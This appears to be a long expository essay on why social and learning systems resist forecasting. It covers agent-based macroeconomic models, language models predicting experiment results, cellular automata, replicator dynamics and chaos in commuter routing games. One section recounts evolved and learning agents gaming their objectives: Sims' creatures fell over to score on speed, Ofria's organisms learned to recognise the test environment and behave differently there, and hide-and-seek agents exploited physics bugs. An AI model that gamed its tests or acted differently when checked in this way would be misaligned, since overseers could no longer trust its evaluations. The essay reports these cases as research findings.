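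The typical errors for GDP (root mean squared errors, roughly in per cent) were as follows:

| Horizon | AR(1) | VAR(1) | VECM | DSGE | Agent-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 year | 1.26 | 1.78 | 0.77 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| 2 years | 2.12 | 4.06 | 1.34 | 2.16 | 2.19 |
| 3 years | 2.89 | 5.83 | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.97 |

(The last three columns convert the percentage differences that the paper reports.)

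The agent-based model did about as well as AR(1), which uses only Austria's past GDP. The VECM, which has no agents, had the smallest error at every horizon shown. For the other quantities, too, most differences between the agent-based model and its rivals were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the models are equally good, because the three-year forecasts overlap heavily and only three non-overlapping ones fit in the decade. In an earlier version, *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model*, Poledna, Miess and Hommes (2020) claimed that the model would "significantly outperform" its rivals in the long run, but the 2023 article claims only that it can compete with them.

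The test also used revised statistics and Austria's input-output tables, which appear four to five years late, so nobody could have made these exact forecasts at the time. Each forecast was also the mean of 500 runs. If an economy could go one of two ways, the mean would lie between them and might describe neither.

One result suggests that missing data cause much of the error. When Poledna and colleagues gave the model the actual future paths of exports, imports and government consumption, its three-year error for GDP fell from about 3.0 to 1.3 per cent. Part of this improvement is arithmetic, since all three are components of GDP. A real forecaster would also have to predict them.

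### Later economic models

A group including Farmer extended this work to 38 countries in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024). They systematically fitted the uncertain parameters to past data and reported lower errors than the original model's. In their example for Austria from 2015 to 2018, the new model predicted consumption well, but every model they tried predicted investment badly.

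*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) tests how much the agents matter. Its model of Austria has the same kind of input-output table as Poledna's and the same fixed recipes for turning inputs into goods, but very different agents. It reports competitive forecasts with about 183,000 times less simulation work, and concludes that the accuracy comes from the table, whatever rules the agents follow. If this is right, a good GDP forecast is little evidence that a model's agents behave like people. But the table may not be essential either, since AR(1), which uses no table, did about as well as Poledna's model.

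Poledna's test period began after the crash of 2008 and ended before the pandemic, and a simple extrapolation is hard to beat in calm years. In *Forecasting economic crises* (2026), Hommes and Poledna turn to the euro area's Great Recession, debt crisis and pandemic. They argue that solving a DSGE model usually means approximating it near a steady state, which suppresses the feedback loops through which crises emerge. An agent-based model keeps those loops, so it has a better chance of producing a crisis. Predicting when a crisis will happen is harder, because the same loops can make the result depend on tiny changes in a parameter, as Bouchaud warned.

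### Language models as forecasters of experiments

A modeller who does not know how people will react to something can now ask a language model, which has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues in *Nature* in July 2026, tested this on 70 survey experiments. The experiments used representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects in total. In each experiment, different groups saw different material, such as two versions of a message, and then answered the same questions.

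The researchers gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, the profile of an invented participant and the material that one group had seen, and asked it to answer as that person would. They did this for many profiles and compared the average answers between groups. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as well as people's pooled forecasts did. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, gives a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of effects. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model cannot simply have memorised the results.

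Forecasts can correlate highly with the true effects and still get their sizes wrong. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and the forecasts are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect but every forecast is double the true figure. According to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper taz, GPT-4 overestimated effects about twofold, and human forecasters exaggerated them too. A forecaster could correct a consistent twofold exaggeration by halving the figures. On a second set of 15 very large studies with 606 effects, GPT-4's correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of experts' pooled forecasts.

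These forecasts are closest to Lorenz's second kind of prediction, because they concern how an average response changes with conditions rather than a trajectory. Unlike the customers at El Farol, the simulated participants answer separately and never react to one another.

Predictions about particular people are much less accurate. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*, a magazine report, describes a test of 27 language models on the reactions of 1,511 Serbian adults to 56 simulated social-media posts. On average the models were right 70.7 per cent of the time, while always choosing the most common reaction would have been right about 79.3 per cent of the time. When choosing only between like and dislike, the best models beat chance, scoring about 65.5 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50. Giving the models more information about each person hardly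 helped. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports that "digital twins", which are language-model imitations of particular people, do not yet reproduce those people's views.

### Measured ceilings

Rich data and many skilled modellers did not produce accurate forecasts of individual lives in the Fragile Families Challenge, which suggests that thin data is not the main obstacle. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes, such as a teenager's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They had thousands of facts about each family, recorded from the child's birth to the age of nine. The best models reached an R² of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes,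 only slightly better than a simple benchmark with four variables.

The errors depended strongly on the family and much less on the technique, so the teams tended to mispredict the same families. Better algorithms applied to the same records would probably not have helped much. The records may have left out something important about those families, or something may have happened to them later that nobody could have predicted from any record.

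Martin and colleagues tried to separate these explanations for messages on Twitter. They took 852 million tweets with links from February 2015 and predicted how often users would retweet each one, using only information available before the tweet went out. Facts about the content gave an R² below 0.05. Facts about the sender, such as the number of followers, gave nearly 0.2. The sender's past success raised it to 0.42, and to 0.48 for tweets with complete data. Adding everything else made almost no difference, so they suspected that much of the remaining variation was chance.

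They then simulated the process on an artificial network of seven million users. A post starts with one user, and everyone who passes it on has a fixed probability of infecting each neighbour. Martin and colleagues started the same post from the same user 1,000 times, and did this for many users and many levels of contagiousness. Knowing the user and the post perfectly cannot reduce the variation among these repeats. If W is the average variance among identical starts and V the variance among all posts, the best possible forecast made at the start has

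R² = 1 − W/V.

With equally contagious posts and realistic rates of spread, this ceiling was 0.93. When contagiousness averaged 0.2 new users for each user who passed the post on, and varied by 15 per cent between posts, the ceiling fell to 0.60, probably because some posts were now more contagious, and more contagious posts reach more users but spread less predictably. Errors in measuring contagiousness lowered the R² further. In one case, the R² dropped from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error grew from 20 to 30 per cent of the true value.

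Martin and colleagues conclude that the realistic limit on prediction is not far from the 0.48 they achieved. The simulation supports this only if real posts vary about as much as the simulated ones, but the simulation's value of 15 per cent was illustrative. If real posts differed less, the ceiling could be closer to 0.93, and better data might still improve predictions a great deal. They also acknowledge that their model of contagion greatly simplifies real sharing.

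### The forecasters' reply

Forecasters can answer that the best score so far is a poor guide to the best possible score. The earlier Twitter model reached 0.34, and Martin and colleagues reached 0.48. Language models have improved more abruptly. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, tested forecasts of the effects in one large behavioural study. The correlation between forecast and actual effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 human experts. More data can also help. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models further on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, which improved the models' predictions even for studies not in the training data.

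They can also point out that both ceilings apply to forecasts made before anything has happened. *Ex ante prediction of cascade sizes on networks of agents* (2011) finds that people's influence on one another makes an outcome harder to predict beforehand but can make it easier to predict very early in the process. The Pólya urn behaves similarly, since its first few draws are a good guide to the final share. A forecaster who keeps watching and revising the forecast can therefore do much better than 0.48.

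This is a good reply for anyone who only needs to prepare for what is coming, but it is less useful to someone who has to act earlier. Martin and colleagues give the example of a film's opening weekend, which is a good guide to its total takings but comes too late to help the studio decide what kind of film to make.

### Telling a real ceiling from a shortage of data

A plateau in accuracy doesn't prove that forecasts have reached the limit of what can be predicted. On Twitter, the R² of predictions based only on facts about content levelled off below 0.05, but a different kind of fact raised it roughly tenfold. Restarting the same population many times from the same state would give stronger evidence of a limit. If the runs still ended in very different states, no further information about the starting state would have let the forecaster predict which ending would occur.

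Even a simulated restart doesn't settle how much can be forecast, because the random numbers stand for causes that the modeller left out. A random number may decide whether a simulated follower passes on a post, while a real follower's choice depends on whether she is looking at her phone. With records of who was online, a forecaster could predict part of what the simulation treats as chance. The ceiling of 0.60 therefore holds for forecasters who know only the sender and the post.

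The most convincing test would be to restart a real population. The Music Lab experiment came close by offering the same songs to several separate groups of listeners. Researchers can use such repeats to estimate W and V and calculate the ceiling in advance. If forecasters who receive more and more information about the starting conditions approach the ceiling on new groups but never reliably exceed it, the ceiling holds for that kind of information. If they reliably exceed it, some of what looked like luck was measurable. The Fragile Families data cannot provide this test because each family appears only once, and two families with identical records may still differ in ways nobody recorded.

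## The case that even the kinds of behaviour cannot be listed in advance

A particle filter can only reweight the simulated copies that a modeller gives it. If El Farol's customers started selling one another their places at the bar, and none of the copies allowed for such sales, reweighting could not forecast them. Hayek's spectator has a similar weakness, because he recognises the ball game from games he already knows. On the third view, populations that learn or evolve will eventually do something that nobody listed in advance.

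The arguments for this view reach different conclusions. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict future knowledge. The biologist Stuart Kauffman, with Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil, argues that evolution creates new functions, so nobody can state the space of possibilities beforehand. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, argued that the only way to learn the outcome of some systems is to run them. Wolfram's obstacle can remain even when a forecaster knows every state the system could be in, whereas a forecaster who faces Kauffman's does not know which variables to record.

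### Popper on future knowledge

Popper attacked *historicism*, the belief that history follows laws from which we can work out its future course. Marx, for example, predicted that capitalism would give way to socialism. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) reconstructs Popper's argument from the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, and that a theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics is impossible.

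The second premise is close to a tautology, because if we knew today what we will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. A chemist who had predicted in 1900 exactly which substance a mould makes to kill bacteria would have discovered penicillin then. McDonough illustrates the whole argument with Thomas Malthus, who forecast mass starvation from the population and resource trends of his day and could not have allowed for later advances in farming.

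But the tautology covers only the content of a discovery. Someone can predict that batteries will be cheaper in ten years without knowing the chemistry that will make them so. Popper admitted that the tautology does not logically prove the premise. Elsewhere he offered a more formal proof that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He also applied this result to societies of interacting predictors, and a population of learning agents is such a society.

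This proof concerns predictors that predict themselves, so it does not apply to an outside observer. A teacher can predict that her pupils will understand long division by next summer because she already understands it. The modeller of El Farol is in the same position as long as the customers' rules all come from a family the modeller wrote down. In the version by Fogel and colleagues, the customers kept producing new formulas, but always of the type the modellers had chosen. Popper's argument applies only when the learners may discover something the observer does not know either.

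The conclusion also does not follow from "strongly influences", since some aspects of history may hardly depend on new knowledge. Popper allowed for this. McDonough quotes his concession that economic theories can predict that certain developments will occur under certain conditions, which resembles Lorenz's second kind of prediction. New knowledge also does not always bring a new kind of behaviour. The telephone let people do something new, but penicillin changed how many people died of infections, a number doctors already recorded.

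McDonough adds that Marx's own books may have helped to falsify his forecast, because capitalists could read about the weaknesses of capitalism and correct them. A published attendance forecast at El Farol can also turn out false because people read it and respond. But El Farol's customers can only choose whether to go, while Marx's readers could respond with policies that nobody had yet invented.

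### New functions in evolution

A physicist who wants to predict how a gas will behave first chooses the variables, such as pressure, volume and temperature. These variables define a *phase space*, the set of all states the gas can be in, and whatever the gas does is a path through that space. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) argue that evolution has no phase space that anyone could state beforehand, because the variables that matter are the functions of an organism's parts, and new functions keep appearing.

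Their main example is the swim bladder, a sac that a fish uses to stay at a constant depth. It evolved from the lungs of lungfish. Water got into some lungs, and the ratio of air to water in the resulting sac could now keep the fish at one depth. This was a new function, which the lung had not evolved to perform. The swim bladder then made new ways of life possible, since a worm or bacterium might evolve to live only in swim bladders. Natural selection favoured the bladder because it helped fish, not because it could house worms, so Longo and colleagues say that it *enables* the worm's way of life but does not cause it. They give similar accounts of jaw bones that became the bones of the middle ear, and of proteins with unrelated functions that became parts of the bacterial flagellum, the whip-like tail some bacteria swim with.

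They then ask whether anyone could name every feature of the human body that might gain a new use in the next three million years, and they expect everyone to answer no. They argue that nobody can name all the surroundings in which people might live, or tell whether such a list was complete. They conclude that we do not know what will happen in evolution, and that "we do not even know what 'can' happen".

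Part of the case rests on large numbers. A protein 200 amino acids long can have any of 20 amino acids at each position, so there are 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible proteins of that length. If each of the universe's roughly 10⁸⁰ particles had made a new one every Planck time (about 10⁻⁴³ seconds) since the universe began, they would have made around 10¹⁴¹ by now, a tiny fraction of the total. Most possible complex molecules will therefore never exist, and which ones do exist depends on history.

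This does not show that the possibilities are impossible to list, since "any of 20 amino acids at each of 200 positions" describes all of them. Longo and colleagues accept that the argument needs a further step. They point out that a cooling glass also passes through very few of its possible arrangements, yet physicists can describe all of these in a single, unchanging phase space. They therefore also claim that the possible uses of a part are indefinite in number and have no order, so no algorithm could list them.

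Whether that claim is true depends on what counts as a kind of behaviour. A population of programs in a computer with fixed memory has a finite number of states, so one could in principle list them all, including those in which some program has found a new function. But the list would not help anyone tell beforehand which states amount to, say, parasitism, just as a list of chess positions would not help anyone tell which contain forks. The descriptions that people will later find useful seem impossible to list in advance, but I don't expect a proof about algorithms to settle whether they are.

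Broad descriptions are easier to list in advance than particular ones. An engineer who had never seen a fish could still work out that an animal in water must sink, float or hover, and so could list the prediction that some animals will hover, but probably not that they will do it using a lung with water in it. A forecaster can also rule out outcomes without listing the possible ones, for example by predicting that no organism will live without a source of energy. Hayek wanted predictions that exclude some outcomes, and the argument of Longo and colleagues does not count against predictions of this kind.

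### Systems with no shortcut

Wolfram's argument is easiest to follow in a *cellular automaton*, a row of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255.

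Under rule 128, a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. A block of 1s surrounded by 0s therefore loses a cell at each end at every step. A block of L cells has L − 2t left after t steps, so we can calculate, without running the automaton, that a block of 1,001 vanishes at step 501. *Computational irreducibility* is the absence of any such shortcut. To know the state of an irreducible system after a million steps, we must run it for a million steps or do an equivalent amount of work. Israeli and Goldenfeld report in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that Wolfram inferred from numerical experiments that most of the complicated-looking rules are irreducible. He suggested that scientists find complex systems so hard to understand because irreducible systems occur in nature.

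Even if he is right, we can still list the possibilities, since every state of the automaton is a row of 0s and 1s. Someone with an exact copy of a population of programs and a faster computer could also forecast the population's future by running the copy ahead of the original. Irreducibility differs from chaos in that better measurement extends a forecast of a chaotic system, whereas an irreducible system has no shortcut even for someone who knows its starting state perfectly.

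Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether irreducible automata might still be predictable in outline. They combined each block of N cells into one broader cell and looked for a new rule for the broader cells. For every possible starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then combining the cells had to give exactly the same row as combining the cells first and then running the new rule for one step.

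Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, applies this to rule 184, a simple model of traffic on one lane. Each 1 is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty and otherwise waits. Suppose an observer divides the road into pairs of cells and records only how many cars each pair holds. A rule for these three values (zero, one or two) reproduces how jams and empty stretches develop, but the observer no longer knows which cell a car occupies when its pair holds only one.

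Rule 146 is a more surprising case, because it produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and recorded a 1 only if all three cells were 1. These groups follow rule 128 exactly, so large solid blocks of 1s shrink at a steady rate. A forecaster can predict when each block will disappear, but not the finer pattern around it.

They found coarse-grained versions for 240 of the 256 rules. They could not tell whether the method fails for the other 16 or only needs larger blocks than their computers could handle. They also argue on theoretical grounds that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse-grained version at a large enough scale.

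The count of 240 is weaker evidence that irreducible systems are predictable than it seems. Many of the 240 rules were simple to begin with, and a coarse-grained version may itself be complicated. Nobody had proved that rule 146 was irreducible, so it may not be. As far as Israeli and Goldenfeld knew, rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules with such a proof, because it can carry out any computation given a suitable first row. The simple coarse-grained version they found for rule 110 shows only that the sequence 01010 never appears after the first row.

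One can check this by hand. Under rule 110, a cell becomes 0 only if its neighbourhood (the cell and its two neighbours) reads 000, 100 or 111. Suppose a new 0 came from 000 or 100. The next cell's neighbourhood then begins with 00, so it must be 001 to produce a 1. The neighbourhood after that begins with 01, and rule 110 turns both 010 and 011 into 1. So a 0 that came from 000 or 100 can never begin the sequence 010. The first 0 in 01010 must therefore have come from 111, which forces the next two neighbourhoods to be 110 and 100. But the middle 0 then comes from 100 and also begins the sequence 010, which is impossible.

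This prediction is very modest, but it rules out some possibilities and holds forever, even in a system that has no general shortcut. Larger blocks let Israeli and Goldenfeld merge more of rule 110's states, from 6 out of 128 with blocks of seven cells to 1,131 out of 4,096 with blocks of twelve. Those mergers remove only details that make no difference in the long run, so the resulting rules are as hard to predict as rule 110 itself. Making a complicated system simple requires discarding details that do affect its course. For example, a coarse description of a system with two chaotic attractors might specify only which attractor the system is on. There is no recipe for choosing which details to drop, and Israeli and Goldenfeld found their blocks by trying many candidates.

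### Learning that can simulate any computer

There is a related result about learning agents, which uses the *replicator equation*, a standard model both of learning and of natural selection:

ẋᵢ = xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx).

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy i, and ẋᵢ is the rate at which that share changes. The table A gives the payoffs for every pair of strategies. (Ax)ᵢ is the average payoff to strategy i against the present population, and xᵀAx is the average payoff across the whole population. A strategy spreads if its payoff is above the population average and declines if it is below.

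Suppose that 50 per cent of a population play rock, 30 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors, and that a win scores 1 and a loss −1. On average, rock scores 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, paper scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and scissors scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The population's average score is zero. Paper's share therefore grows at a rate of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, while rock's falls at 0.05 and scissors' at 0.04. As paper becomes more common, scissors will start to do better.

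The same equation describes a single learner if xᵢ is the probability of choosing action i. It is the continuous-time version of *multiplicative weights*, in which the learner multiplies each action's probability by a factor that rises with that action's payoff, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Learning by the replicator equation is *no-regret*, which means that the learner's long-run average payoff is at least as high as the best single action would have achieved against the same opponents.

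Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, proved that replicator dynamics can approximate essentially any smooth dynamical system as closely as one likes, given a suitable table of payoffs. They built a game in which the learners trace out the attractor of Lorenz's equations, a famous case of chaos. Someone who knows that a population learns in this way, but not which game it is playing, can therefore rule out almost no course of events. This comes closer than Wolfram's argument to showing that the kinds of behaviour cannot be listed in advance, but the conclusion holds only for someone who does not know the game. The no-regret guarantee about average payoffs also still holds when the learning is chaotic.

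A year later, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, went further and proved that in some games replicator dynamics can simulate any *Turing machine*. This is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of instructions, and it either halts or runs forever. The proof starts from a result in the mathematics of fluids by Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, who constructed a flow on a 17-dimensional sphere. A flow is a rule that gives every point a direction and a speed. Each starting tape corresponds to a point on the sphere, and each possible output corresponds to a region. The path starting at that point enters the region if and only if the machine halts with that output.

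Andrade and colleagues next turned this flow into a population model. They extended it to the space around the sphere so that nearby paths approach the sphere, then shifted everything so that all 18 coordinates were positive and each could stand for the size of a species. But the growth of one species depends on products of the sizes of many others, while a table of payoffs covers only pairs.

To get round this, Andrade and colleagues used a known trick that treats each product as an extra species. If w = yz, the percentage growth rate of w is the sum of those of y and z. Once every product has its own species, each growth rate is a weighted sum of sizes, so the model needs only interactions between pairs of species. Converting sizes into shares of a total then gives the replicator equation for a particular game. They show that (76 choose 18) + 1 strategies are enough, about 1.25 × 10¹⁷,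 though they expect far fewer would do.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every machine and every tape, whether the machine will halt. Any such method would be wrong about a machine that applies the method to its own description and then does the opposite of what the method predicts. If some method could always determine whether learning in Andrade and colleagues' game will reach a given set of states, one could use it to determine whether any machine halts, by translating the machine and its tape into a starting point and a set of states. So no such method exists for the game either. Someone watching the game will eventually see the learners reach the set if they ever do, but if they have not reached it after a billion steps, they may still do so later.

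### What the theorem leaves open

Andrade and colleagues say that the undecidability may not hold for specific games. For example, proofs exist that learning converges in potential games, where a single quantity tracks every player's gain from changing strategy. They also describe convergence to an equilibrium as a special case of reaching a set of states, and conclude that this convergence is undecidable in general. That conclusion needs a further argument, because a special case of an undecidable problem can be easy. For example, no method can tell for every program whether it halts, but a program without loops always halts. The sets of states in the proof encode a machine's output, and nothing in the construction makes them equilibria.

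The theorem also concerns continuous time, while practical learning algorithms move in steps. Multiplicative weights follows the replicator equation only approximately, and the bound that Andrade and colleagues obtain for the error grows exponentially with the number of steps. They can make the steps small enough to simulate any computation of fixed length correctly, but they cannot choose one step size that works for every computation, because nobody knows beforehand how long a machine will run. They left open whether multiplicative weights can simulate every Turing machine.

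The starting state also has to be exact. A tape can hold any amount of information, so the simulation must distinguish starting points that are arbitrarily close together. Real learners experiment and make mistakes, which adds noise. In *Noise vs Computational Intractability in Dynamics*, Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012) proved that some simple systems have long-run statistics that no algorithm can calculate, and that adding even a little random noise at every step makes these statistics computable. Roughly speaking, the noise erases differences below a certain size, so the system can no longer store an unlimited tape.

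Noise therefore makes the trajectory harder to forecast but the distribution of outcomes easier to calculate, at least in principle. The calculation may still be infeasible in practice for a game with 10¹⁷ strategies. But for noisy learners, the theorem of Andrade and colleagues is not a good reason to think that no method can predict the long-run pattern.

Even without noise, the theorem does not show that new kinds of behaviour will appear. Every state the game can reach is a list of shares that add up to one, and the sets in the proof are all known in advance, but no general method can decide whether the population will reach a particular set. Undecidability therefore affects prediction at the level of the regime, not the repertoire.

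### Surprises in practice

Researchers who evolve programs or simulated creatures have often failed to foresee what would evolve. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects first-hand accounts of such cases. In one, Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for their average speed over the ground, hoping they would evolve to walk or crawl. Instead they evolved tall, stiff bodies and fell over, which gave them a high average speed during the short test.

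In another, Charles Ofria wanted to remove any mutation that made his digital organisms copy themselves faster. He paused the simulation after each mutation, tested the mutant in a separate environment, and deleted it if it copied itself too quickly. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves there, while still copying themselves as fast as before in the main population.

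These accounts are good evidence that competent designers overlook possibilities. They are little help in estimating how often this happens, because people remember and submit the surprising runs and forget the others. They are also weak evidence that nobody could have foreseen the results. A physicist who knew that Sims measured speed over a few seconds might well have foreseen that creatures could score well by falling.

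*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a better-documented case. Two teams of learning agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with boxes and ramps that they could move and lock in place. The hiders earned a reward when the seekers could see none of them, and the seekers earned one when they could see at least one hider. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move.

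Over hundreds of millions of rounds, each team's new strategy gave the other team a new problem. At first the seekers chased the hiders. The hiders then learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place, and the seekers learned to push a ramp against the wall and climb over. The hiders responded by locking the ramps during their preparation time. The seekers then learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. In response, the hiders learned to lock every box before the seekers could move.

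OpenAI reported that it had not known the environment allowed some of these strategies, including riding on boxes. Agents could ride boxes because they moved by applying a force to their own bodies, whether or not they were standing on the floor. An agent that held on to the box beneath it therefore pulled the box along. Some hiders also exploited the simulated physics to push ramps out of the playing area. By contrast, a designer who puts ramps next to walls has some reason to expect agents to climb.

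As in the swim bladder example, each strategy enabled the next without any designer having planned it, but here the phase space never changed. It consisted of the positions and movements of the agents, boxes and ramps, and riding on boxes was possible from the first round. The designers had written the rule about forces but had not worked out everything it allowed. Closer testing of the physics might have revealed box riding, though that is easier to say in hindsight.

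Later work on *open-endedness*, a system's capacity to keep producing new things, makes this dependence on the observer explicit. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both *novel* and *learnable*. The products are novel if the observer's model, once fixed at any point, gets worse at predicting later products, and learnable if the observer's predictions improve with more of the system's history to learn from. A screen of random static is not open-ended, because studying it never improves the observer's predictions.

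A system can meet this definition even if its phase space can be listed in advance. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that learned to beat the best human players at Go, as open-ended within its narrow domain, even though the rules of Go determine every possible position. The definition also suggests testing the third view by listing the expected kinds of behaviour at some date, leaving the list unchanged, and counting how many later kinds are missing from it. In hide-and-seek, a list written when the seekers had just learned to use ramps would probably have omitted riding on boxes, but one written after the first ride could easily have included the hiders' response, since they already knew how to lock things.

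## How fast small differences grow among learning agents

Even a forecaster who could list everything the hide-and-seek players might do would eventually be unable to predict the course of a particular game. How soon depends on how fast small differences between runs grow. For one very simple population of learners, we can work out this growth rate in a few lines of algebra.

### Two roads

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, study commuters who choose between two roads every morning. Let N be the number of commuters and x the share who take the first road. The travel time on each road is proportional to the number of people on it. Suppose it is 0.3Nx on the first road and 0.7N(1 − x) on the second. The first road then takes N(x − 0.7) longer than the second, so the travel times are equal when 70 per cent of commuters choose the first. Let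 b be this balanced share.

The commuters learn by multiplicative weights, with a low cost counting as a high payoff. The effect is easiest to follow in the log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), which are zero at an even split and positive when most people take the first road. If x′ is the next day's share,

ln(x′/(1 − x′)) = ln(x/(1 − x)) − a(x − b).

Here a is the number of commuters multiplied by their learning rate. If the first road is too full, x is above b and the log-odds fall. The larger a is, the more commuters switch at once.

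If x equals b exactly, it stays there. Suppose instead that it differs from b by a small amount d. Near b, the log-odds change 1/(b(1 − b)) times as fast as the share, so they are off by d/(b(1 − b)). Overnight they fall by ad. Converting the result back into a share gives a new difference of

d × (1 − a·b(1 − b)).

The difference dies out only if the factor in brackets is between −1 and 1, so the steady state is stable only if a·b(1 − b) is below 2.

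With b = 0.7, the limit is a ≈ 9.5. If the learning rate is 0.01, 900 commuters will settle down, because a small difference shrinks to 89 per cent of its size each day (and changes sign, since they overcorrect). With 1,000 commuters it grows by 10 per cent each day, and with 2,000 it more than triples each day. The individuals learn in the same way in all three cases, but the difference in cost between the roads grows with the number of people, so a larger crowd reacts more strongly to the same imbalance.

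### An average that holds without a steady state

Even if the share never settles, its long-run average is easy to predict. Write L for the log-odds. Adding up the rule over T days gives

(average of x) − b = (L at the start − L at the end) / (aT).

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero because L stays within fixed bounds. L rises only on days when x is below b, and by less than ab, so it can never climb more than ab above its steady-state value. Similarly, it can never drop more than a(1 − b) below that value. These limits are a distance a apart, so once L is between them, the average over T days is within 1/T of b, or within one percentage point after 100 days.

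For example, take b = 0.7 and a = 20, which corresponds to the 2,000 commuters. The shares can then repeat every three days:

| Day | Share on the first road | Log-odds | Factor for a small difference by the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.129 | −1.91 | −1.25 |
| 2 | 0.99993 | 9.51 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.971 | 3.51 | 0.44 |

The three shares average 0.70, although the share is never near 0.70. A forecast of the average would be correct but not much use to a commuter. It would also be a poor guide to the cost, because bad days add more to the cost than good days take away. Chotibut and colleagues show that the average total cost, divided by the lowest possible cost, is 1 plus the variance of x divided by b(1 − b). In this cycle that comes to 1.78, so the average total cost is 78 per cent higher than at the steady state.

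The last column of the table gives the factor that multiplies a small difference in log-odds on each day of the cycle. This factor is 1 − a·x(1 − x), which comes from the same calculation as before, applied at x instead of b. Over the whole cycle, the three factors reduce a difference to about 54 per cent of its size, which gives a Lyapunov exponent of about −0.2 per day. At a = 20, then, differences grow very fast near the steady state but shrink once the crowd is in the cycle. A forecaster who knows which day of the cycle it is can predict the share on any later day.

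### What the proofs of chaos establish

Chotibut and colleagues prove that if b is not exactly 0.5, a cycle of length three exists whenever a is large enough, but they give no general formula for how large a must be. By a well-known theorem, a rule of this type with a cycle of length three also has cycles of every other length and is *Li–Yorke chaotic*. This means that there is an uncountably infinite set of starting points such that the runs from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then move apart again.

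The commuters with a = 20 are therefore chaotic in this sense, yet their three-day cycle attracts almost every starting share. A share picked at random has zero probability of being one of the chaotic starting points. So a proof of Li–Yorke chaos does not show that a typical run is hard to forecast. Showing that requires a positive Lyapunov exponent for typical starting points.

For some values of a, typical runs do appear to be chaotic. Chotibut and colleagues simulate the crowd with b = 0.7, a starting share of 0.2 and increasing values of a. At the lowest values, the share settles at 0.7. As a increases, the share alternates between two values, then cycles through four, and then moves irregularly on a chaotic attractor. Larger values of a can bring regular cycles back, as in the example with a = 20, so adding commuters does not always make the crowd less predictable.

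If the two roads are equally good (b = 0.5), almost every run ends in a two-day cycle whenever a is above 8. At a = 20, the share of agents on the first road alternates between about 0.7 and 99.3 per cent. Nearly everyone takes one road one day and the other road the next, so congestion is almost as bad as possible, but the pattern is easy to forecast.

In the chaotic range, forecasters can still predict how often each share will occur. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026) describes these long-run frequencies by a *natural invariant measure*, a distribution of shares that the rule leaves unchanged and that typical runs from some range of starting points reproduce over time. Averages over this distribution give the long-run payoffs and costs. But the same crowd may have two such distributions, or a chaotic attractor alongside a stable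 cycle. The average share is b on both, while the average cost may depend on which basin the crowd started in.

Adapting the size of learning steps does not necessarily remove the chaos. In *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023) let commuters take large steps when the two roads have done about equally well in the past and smaller steps when one has been clearly better. They prove that Li–Yorke chaos still occurs but, as with a = 20, not how many starting points behave this way. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (2022) reports that memory loss can prevent chaos in similar games.

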